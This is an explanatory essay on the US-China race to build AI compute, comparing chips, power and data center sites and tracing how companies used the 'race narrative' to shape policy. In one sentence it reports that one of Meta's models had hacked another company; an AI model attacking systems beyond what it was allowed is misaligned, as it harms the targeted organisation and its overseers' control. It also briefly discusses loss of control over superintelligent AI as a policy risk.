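# The US-China race to build AI capacity: are governments or competing companies driving it?

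## What AI capacity is and how much each country has

The United States and China are adding computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) at a speed with few precedents in peacetime industry. Politicians usually describe this as a race between two nations. Many people in the industry describe a second race, between companies, in which each firm builds because its rivals do. It is unclear how much of the construction each race explains.

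Both countries are building compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Before the chips can be used, someone has to mount them in servers, wire thousands of servers together, and house them in a building with enough cooling and electricity. AI capacity means the compute from chips that have been installed and powered in this way.

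Engineers usually give the size of a data center in watts, because the power supply limits what the building can run. One gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, is about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). The same article reports a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that five data centers of that size will open this year. Epoch AI tracks chips and data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and supplies much of the public data in this field.

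### The scarcest link

A company that wants to turn money into capacity has to buy chips, house them, power them and connect them, and its total depends on whichever of these it has least of. Leaving buildings and networks aside, the arithmetic fits on one line:

$$C = c \cdot \min\left(N, \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

Here *C* is usable compute, *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the power that reaches them, *p* is the power one chip draws, including its share of the server and network, and *c* is the performance of one chip. If a site has 100,000 chips but power for only 50,000, it can use only 50,000, and more chips would add no capacity. American builders are mostly short of power (*P*), or of the time it takes to get it. Chinese builders are short of chips (*N*), and the performance of each chip (*c*) is also low.

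Developers want compute both for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute, and adds that researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic has a stake in this because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter limits on the chips they can buy. But Chinese developers say much the same. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*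 (Ostrovsky, 2026) presents his remark alongside the American figures.

The computing power used to train a leading AI model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Companies serve their paying users through inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Each answer takes up chip time, so a company without spare compute has to ration its service, raise its prices or turn customers away. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, studied computing services in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). According to official counts in the report, models in China handled 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Training has accounted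 for more than 70% of demand for computing power until now, but CAICT expects inference to account for more than 70% in future.

More compute does not improve models at a fixed rate. Epoch AI estimates, as quoted by Ostrovsky, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which is a smaller lag than one would expect from the chip figures. Part of the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

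### What one gigawatt costs

Bernstein, an investment research firm, has estimated that one gigawatt of AI data center costs about $35 billion to build with Nvidia's GB200 generation of chips. GPUs account for some 39% of that, or nearly $14 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports Bernstein's figures, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, the backup units that bridge a power cut 4%, cooling about 4%, and data storage at most 1.5%. The remainder covers networking, the other parts of the servers, and the land and shell. The price is probably rising with each generation of chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a higher, though rough, figure for Nvidia's newest systems.

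These are construction costs, and they leave out the electricity bill. Epoch AI has modeled what a one-gigawatt site costs its owner per year, spreading the price of servers and buildings over their working lives and adding the running costs. The answer is $8.5 billion. The inputs allow a reader to work out how much of this is electricity. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to what the computers draw, the computers run at 71% of their maximum on average, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

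$$10^6\ \text{kW} \times 1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8760\ \text{h} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590\ \text{million}$$

Electricity is about 7% of the total yearly cost. The equipment's lifespan affects that total far more. If the owner has to replace servers and networking after three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and the increase is seven times the electricity bill.

Early access to power therefore attracts data centers more than cheap power does. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper urging democracies to build faster, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the returns on data centers in a range of countries. In their model, a one-year delay costs an American site of 100 megawatts (MW, a tenth of a gigawatt) more than $500 million over its life. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. Computing equipment makes up the large majority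 of the investment and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor has little effect on returns.

### Chips

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is the peak number of 8-bit operations it performs per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.76.

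Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same study, puts the gap at roughly 25 to one. Nvidia is expected to make about four times as many chips, and the rest of the gap comes from the higher performance of each chip.

Anthropic's paper cites an almost identical figure, that Huawei will produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Both numbers match McGuire's analysis and seem to come from it. But McGuire offered two cases, and the 4% comes from the one he called very aggressive, in which Huawei produces twice what the highest public estimates implied, while his middle case gives a lower figure.

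| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | 6.75 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% (6% at most) |

McGuire and Anthropic both argue for strict controls on chip exports, but their estimates agree with Epoch AI's, so they are unlikely to have played down Huawei. The estimates are not fully independent, though, because they all draw on the same published specifications. A more serious limitation is that they compare two companies, Nvidia and Huawei, rather than two countries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and buyers all over the world install them. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those from smaller Chinese designers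 such as Hygon.

Huawei's AI chip shortage comes mainly from a lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Chinese manufacturers still make little of it. Epoch AI estimated where the memory for this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips would come from. Half of the chips, 750,000, use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use up foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in during 2025, 80,000 depend on newly smuggled supplies, and the remaining 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can deliver and that the company has put off selling them abroad.

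H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, and chips may do better or worse in use. Most of the differences count against Huawei. DeepSeek's engineers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which makes the chips harder to use fully. But much of inference depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and on that measure Huawei's new Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar, if Epoch AI's guess of a $20,000 price is right.

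### The largest sites

Chip sales do not show where the chips end up, so Epoch AI studied a single Chinese campus, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It published the study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), in November 2026. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses leaves it as heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, about 286 MW in total. The analysts concluded that three of the four were running, because blurred, colored traces over the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, and water vapor seemed to hang over a tower in one image. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, allowing four months between sale and installation, to work out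 which chips were probably inside.

They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceX site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Colossus 2 is also growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a database entry from the end of November, already lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%.

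Horinger may not represent China as a whole, but Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two other campuses likely to match or slightly exceed it. A July report by James (2026), *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, seems to contradict them. It relayed a claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. James also reported that Z.ai was running several clusters of 10,000 chips. At Horinger's power use per chip, each cluster would draw about 15 MW, so a gigawatt could power more than 60 of them. Both accounts can be right if the gigawatt is the capacity of the buildings and the grid connection, and Z.ai has not yet installed enough chips to use it all.

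AI capacity seems to cost about the same per gigawatt in both countries. Epoch AI's running record of one Chinese campus, *Huawei Horinger*, lists $6.4 billion of investment for 170 MW of computers in use. That is $38 billion per gigawatt, about the same as Bernstein's figure for a site full of Nvidia chips, though each Huawei Ascend 910C has less than a third of the computing power of an Nvidia B200.

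The gap between Horinger and the world's largest site will probably grow. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, once the one building now under construction opens. Epoch AI found in June that the capacity of the world's largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, the largest site in early 2028 would have more than six million H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have about 2% as many.

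### Gigawatts and electricity

Gigawatt figures for whole countries are less exact and often include data center capacity used for things other than AI. American data centers of all kinds used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, over 4% of the national total, according to an International Energy Agency estimate quoted in Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* That is an average draw of about 21 GW. *In US-China AI data center race* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, forecasts 118 GW of American data center capacity by 2030 and expects the United States to keep a substantial lead over China until then. Capacity is always larger than average draw, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the forecast still implies growth of several times within six years and assumes that builders will find enough power.

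China is ahead in electricity. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the main AI input in which America is least competitive. The gap in yearly additions is even larger than the gap in totals. In 2024 China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity by its official count, while the United States added about 50 GW. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, which run for only part of the day, so its advantage in usable energy from new capacity is smaller than eight to one, though still large.

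This does little for Chinese compute. About 113,000 chips at Horinger use 170 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Huawei would need about 665,000 chips to use another gigawatt, which is 44% of what Epoch AI expects it to make this year. Its entire annual output would use a little over 2 GW, well under 1% of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. Beyond that point, even doubling or tripling *P* would not increase *C*.

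If an American company buys enough Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt site but its utility can deliver only 400 MW for the coming year, 60% of the chips stay switched off. Waiting a year for the missing 600 MW would cost the company more than $3 billion, if the Carnegie estimate scales with size. That much electricity for the year would cost about $350 million at Epoch AI's prices, so the company could pay several times the normal rate for power and still lose less than it would by waiting.

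Many data center developers have decided to generate their own power. *How AI is powered* (2026), by Better Data Center Project, a group that studies the industry's emissions, counts 177 GW of planned gas plants that would supply data centers directly rather than the public grid. That is more than all the capacity DIGITIMES forecasts for 2030, so developers will presumably abandon or postpone much of it. The plans still show how strongly developers prefer paying for their own gas power to waiting for a grid connection.

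### Why the counts disagree

Nobody has a full inventory of the world's AI chips, and published estimates of each country's share differ widely. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025), a simulation study from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, puts China's share of global "intelligent computing" at 39% and the US share at 31%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. The Carnegie paper places almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025.

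Qian and Liu credit their figures to a CAICT white paper that they date to 2024, but the link in their reference leads to a translation of the September 2021 edition, *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which covers 2020. The totals in that edition do not produce 39%. CAICT put all of China's computing power at 135 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), classed more than 40% of this as intelligent computing, and put the world's intelligent computing at 107 exaflops, which gives China about half of the world's intelligent computing. The 39% most likely comes from a later edition, and anyone who quotes it would need to find out which.

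The method explains much of the gap. CAICT estimated the world's stock by multiplying the number of AI accelerator chips shipped in each of the last six years by the average speed of a chip that year, adding up the results, and converting them to 32-bit arithmetic. This counts every accelerator, old or new, whether it is in a large cluster or alone in an office server. Using average speeds can overstate the capacity of a country that buys many slow chips. Converting to 32-bit arithmetic probably also understates the newest chips' lead, because their speed has improved most at the 8-bit and 4-bit precision that modern AI uses. Shipment figures may also miss processors that companies such as Google build for their own data centers.

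The age of the data matters at least as much. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows about 36-fold in three years. The chips that existed in 2020 are now a negligible share of the total, so knowing who owned them is almost no help in working out who holds capacity in 2026.

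Epoch AI's numbers have weaknesses too. Its *AI data centers* reports that its database of individual sites covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The missing part may not resemble the rest. Smuggled chips and undisclosed sites would both make China's capacity look smaller than it is. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have," though he considers the American lead clear on most measures.

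The Chinese government's own statistics nonetheless support the same conclusion as Epoch AI's. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council, gives the official figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, the second-largest stock in the world. Comparing this with the other estimates requires knowing the precision of the operations counted. Tao gives an earlier official total, 788 exaflops in June 2025, in 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so if the newer figure uses the same unit, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is only slightly more than Colossus 2 alone has eleven months later. If the officials counted 8-bit operations, the equivalent falls to about 800,000 H100s. The figure may well leave out chips that Chinese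 companies use abroad, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the conclusion.

Some of this stock is little used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how well China uses its AI computing centers, found large differences in how busy they were. It singled out centers that local governments and state-owned investors had built as able to deliver more than they did. The chips in such centers count toward the national total, and the buildings have power, but they add little to China's AI capacity without customers or suitable software. CAICT's April 2026 study describes American companies as far ahead in AI chips, and China as still partly dependent on Nvidia, AMD and Intel for its most advanced processors.

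## How the building came to be described as a national race

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, by recent estimates. American executives and officials have nonetheless warned since 2017 that their country could soon lose an AI race. Researchers use the term "race narrative" for the claim that the two countries are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win. People have used it to call for lighter privacy rules in 2018, bigger military budgets around 2021, limits on chip exports from 2022 and, by 2025, power plants.

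### From a Chinese plan to American military budgets

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong to define AI as a weapon. A commentary from the think tank that had hosted him, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), criticized some people in the military and Silicon Valley for scoffing at the Chinese plan. The commentary misstated the plan's target date as 2025. Schmidt's forecast has not held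 up, since Chinese models still trail American ones.

At about the same time, in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to the New Yorker. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." That is one person's opinion, but the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who retells the episode in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, also found that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, as a state AGI project on that scale would require.

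Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), used the threat of Chinese competition to ward off regulation. In April 2018 senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". Asked what kind of regulation would do harm, he brought up face recognition. In the answer that VentureBeat printed, he said companies should get special consent for it, but Americans still had to be free to innovate or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* noted that this was an odd example for a hearing on privacy. China already had three billion-dollar face recognition companies, while the United States had none. In his notes for the hearing, Zuckerberg had also prepared to argue that breaking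 up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

Companies that sold to the military had a more direct interest in describing AI development as a national race. Alex Karp of Palantir, which makes data analysis software, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepared data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Liu presents the warnings alongside the contracts, which suggests a link, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy software.

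In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by Schmidt, made many of the same requests. Industry insiders held many of its seats. The commission warned that the country was unprepared and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was one of the officials behind the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports.

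### A race that somebody wins

Schmidt and the commission had mostly described a long industrial and military competition. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022, a more dramatic idea took hold in Washington. On this view, AGI might be only a few years away, and once AI systems could do AI research, they would quickly improve themselves until they were far more capable than people (superintelligence). The first country to get there could then dominate the others before they caught up. Paul Triolo, who analyzes Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI, then began to worry that China in particular would reach AGI first and gain unspecified advantages. By January 2025, Axios reporters had concluded from background conversations that Biden's senior officials took every step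 to keep China from getting there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument at length in June 2024 in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reconstructs his case on safety, which is that a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to make AI safe during the most dangerous months, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

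Rendall and his co-authors doubt several steps in the plan. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without launching a preventive war, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than Americans could bear. Washington would have to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. These objections are fair, but they leave open whether a narrower lead would be safer.

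Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well believe what he wrote, but he also makes money if people build what he recommended.

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea to a wider public. Later in 2024, seven years after Altman claimed that China had such a project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

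The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code that linked to a five-point plan. Later that year Wang and Schmidt co-wrote a strategy paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which Rendall and colleagues quote at length. Wang and Schmidt were two of the people who had done most to spread the race narrative, but they warned in the paper that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

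### The electron gap

Aschenbrenner had asked for power as well as chips, and in 2025 OpenAI made electricity a measure of the race. Its September policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), used "Electron Gap" for the difference between what China and the United States were adding to their power supply. On October 27 Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, repeated the phrase in a letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a public post about the letter, OpenAI called electrons "the new oil". Lehane wrote that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. He asked for a national target of 100 GW a year, about double what the United States had added in 2024. Stargate, OpenAI's own data center program, was committed to 10 GW in total, and Lehane explained that the target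 would also cover ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants.

Most of the letter's eleven pages are requests. Lehane wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centers. He also wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, a national reserve of copper, aluminum and rare earths, and quicker environmental permits. He asked for faster grid connections for data centers that could cut their power use at busy times. He also made requests that had little to do with electricity, such as protecting companies that cooperated with a federal AI testing center from state laws on the safety of advanced models. OpenAI offered to help establish classified data centers for the government under the name "Classified Stargate".

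The 2024 figures are sound, but they do not show that China is ahead in AI, because Chinese builders are short of chips, not power. American builders are short of power, and would be just as short if China had built nothing that year. The comparison with China added a national security reason for the government to help them.

The letter soon became awkward for OpenAI. Shortly after the company sent it, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee" behind data center financing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). She withdrew the remark within days, and White House officials said they were not considering such help. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in November connected her remark with OpenAI's written requests for tax credits and loans. Friar's remark was about financing data centers, whereas Lehane had asked for loans and guarantees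 for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment, which would have helped OpenAI indirectly. The wider tax credit, however, would have lowered the cost of AI data centers like OpenAI's.

Zuckerberg made a similar comparison in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's essay on superintelligence. He wrote that countries like China were bringing more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week, and that the United States would have to build energy and data centers faster to stay competitive. The nuclear figure is almost certainly wrong, because it comes to at least 26 GW a year and the entire nuclear fleet China has been building since the 1980s is only about 60 GW. The figure would be much too low for all types of power plant combined, since China added an average of more than 8 GW a week in 2024.

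Opponents of the race narrative have also inflated the figures for China's power growth. Arbel and Tokson wrote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire US grid has. By OpenAI's figures, China added about a third of the US grid's total capacity that year.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Zuckerberg's 2018 argument about face recognition later became a standard reply to almost any proposed AI law. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year the American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China,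 and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

By May 2025, both parties in Congress were describing AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that month at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The campaign continued in August, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

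The White House reasons in much the same way. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies" regardless of whether China would do the same. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

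In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at serious risk, though he allowed that extra time for safety work might make sense when American companies were more than a few months ahead. Instead of a fixed review period, he proposed that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that its engineers could repair important systems before release. He also asked for looser rules on training data and distillation. He backed limits on chip exports to rivals but opposed restrictions on foreign open-source models. These positions suit a company that wants to release models quickly and learn from other people's models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models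 had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg considers a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because people always want to use the most advanced model. That gives Meta at least as much reason to fear OpenAI or Google as it gives the United States to fear China. Losing a customer to another American company hurts Meta just as much as losing one to a Chinese company, but it would give senators less reason to worry.

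### Whether the story serves companies

Liu based much of her article on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 academic paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how people in the technology industry have used the race narrative over time and which policies they wanted, from export controls to military partnerships to lighter regulation. In Liu's account of the findings in Transformer, the narrative stayed much the same, but the policies changed as different people gained influence.

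Under Biden, the influential group included Schmidt, the research organizations RAND and CSET, and the foundation Open Philanthropy. They tended to believe that AGI was near and that the United States should deny China the chips to reach it, ideas that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also promoted. Under Trump, influence passed to investors and officials close to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Kratsios, who received OpenAI's letter, had been a managing director at Scale. Several people in this group doubt that AGI is near and think America wins when the world runs on American technology. Anthropic wants to cut China off from advanced chips and Nvidia wants to sell them there, but both present their policies as the way to win.

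Liu discloses several ties that could bear on her account. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation funded RAND and CSET, two of the organizations she describes as shaping Biden's policy. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The money connects Liu to people who favor tighter controls, but she criticizes them along with everyone else. Her article is therefore harder to dismiss as a service to its funder, though she may still have been gentler with some of them than an outsider would be.

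The historical record shows who told the story and what they asked for. It is much weaker evidence of how much the story changed policy, because officials who already feared China would have needed little persuading. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, thinks the effect is large. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she told Liu. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

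The race narrative can also hurt companies. Nvidia has lost sales in China to export controls that officials justified by citing the race. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, they have a reason to keep foreigners out of the market and even to review and license American models. The industry as a whole has probably gained from the narrative so far, but it has less control over how officials use it than the critics sometimes imply.

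### Whether the story is true

A claim can be correct even if companies profit from it. Hardly anyone denies that the two countries compete in AI. Graylin accepts this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, even while criticizing the race narrative. People disagree about whether China is seeking AGI at all. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) says it is not, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the real race to AGI as one among mostly American companies. People also dispute whether one country could win the competition permanently. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, make the most detailed case against the narrative on this point.

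Arbel and Tokson first argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended, for practical purposes, when Americans landed on the Moon, but countries develop military AI continuously, and new weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into lasting submission. They argue that politicians who mean this by winning should say so openly.

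This is convincing for AI that improves at roughly its present pace. It is less convincing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and the leader's advantage compounds. Zuckerberg raises the possibility that such a system could get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, giving its owner more effective compute than everyone else combined. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that China may be better placed there because it builds so much generating capacity. But the hardware is mostly chips, and China is far behind in chips, so a hardware bottleneck would more likely protect the American lead than erase it.

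They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can reliably control it would be "a race toward a brick wall". That may be right, although the danger doesn't rule out the possibility that the race has a finish line.

They also argue that knowledge spreads to rivals, so a leader who speeds up speeds them up too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. The company disclosed little about the method, but competitors now knew that it worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges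 with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese developers.

Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models fits this account well. In July 2026 oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, also found that open-source models keep catching up with the leading models within months, though it expects this to depend on how well companies learn to protect their models.

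Arbel and Tokson name two technologies that have not leaked: stealth aircraft, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on advanced chips. Countries have kept leads in both for decades because the advantage lies in factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Arbel and Tokson treat AI as different, which is reasonable for models, but AI capacity depends on chips from this kind of factory. The Hudson Institute, which wants the United States to guard its lead in compute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chip factories can't be copied within months, as ideas can, so the leakage argument is weakest for computing capacity, the part of AI on which companies spend the most.

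Arbel and Tokson's remaining objection is that being first brings little commercial reward. Customers switch easily between models, many care more about price than about having the most capable one, and the companies at the top of the rankings change places monthly. Arbel and Tokson admit strong arguments on both sides. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, starts from the opposite assumption. It models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, so companies invest more than the benefit to society justifies. Because the large reward for winning is an assumption, the paper cannot settle whether it exists. The frequent changes at the top suggest that no company has yet secured a lasting lead, although all of them are spending as if one were possible.

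Defenders of the race can give up the finish line and still say that a lead is worth having, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose two developers are on the same path and one is *L* months behind. If the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of *G* each year, the leader's newest model has had more training compute than the follower's by the ratio

$$R = G^{L/12}$$

At the recent growth rate of about 4.2 times a year, a seven-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2.3, and Zuckerberg's two months by a factor of 1.3. If growth sped up to twentyfold a year, the same seven months would mean a factor of nearly six. A lead that stays constant in months therefore becomes more valuable as progress accelerates, even if nobody reaches a decisive threshold. In a fast-moving field such as cyberattack and defense, having the better model for a few months could do lasting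 good or harm.

Arbel and Tokson accept a mild version of this view. They think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any important industry, and that the way to keep it is through chip design, lithography, data centers and power. They object to treating the lead as a reason not to weigh costs and benefits as usual. The size of the lead supports their objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's and argues that safety rules would barely affect the outcome. A one-month delay would reduce the American lead in models by about a seventh, and probably less, because a company can keep training while it waits to release. A later release also gives foreign developers less time to copy the model.

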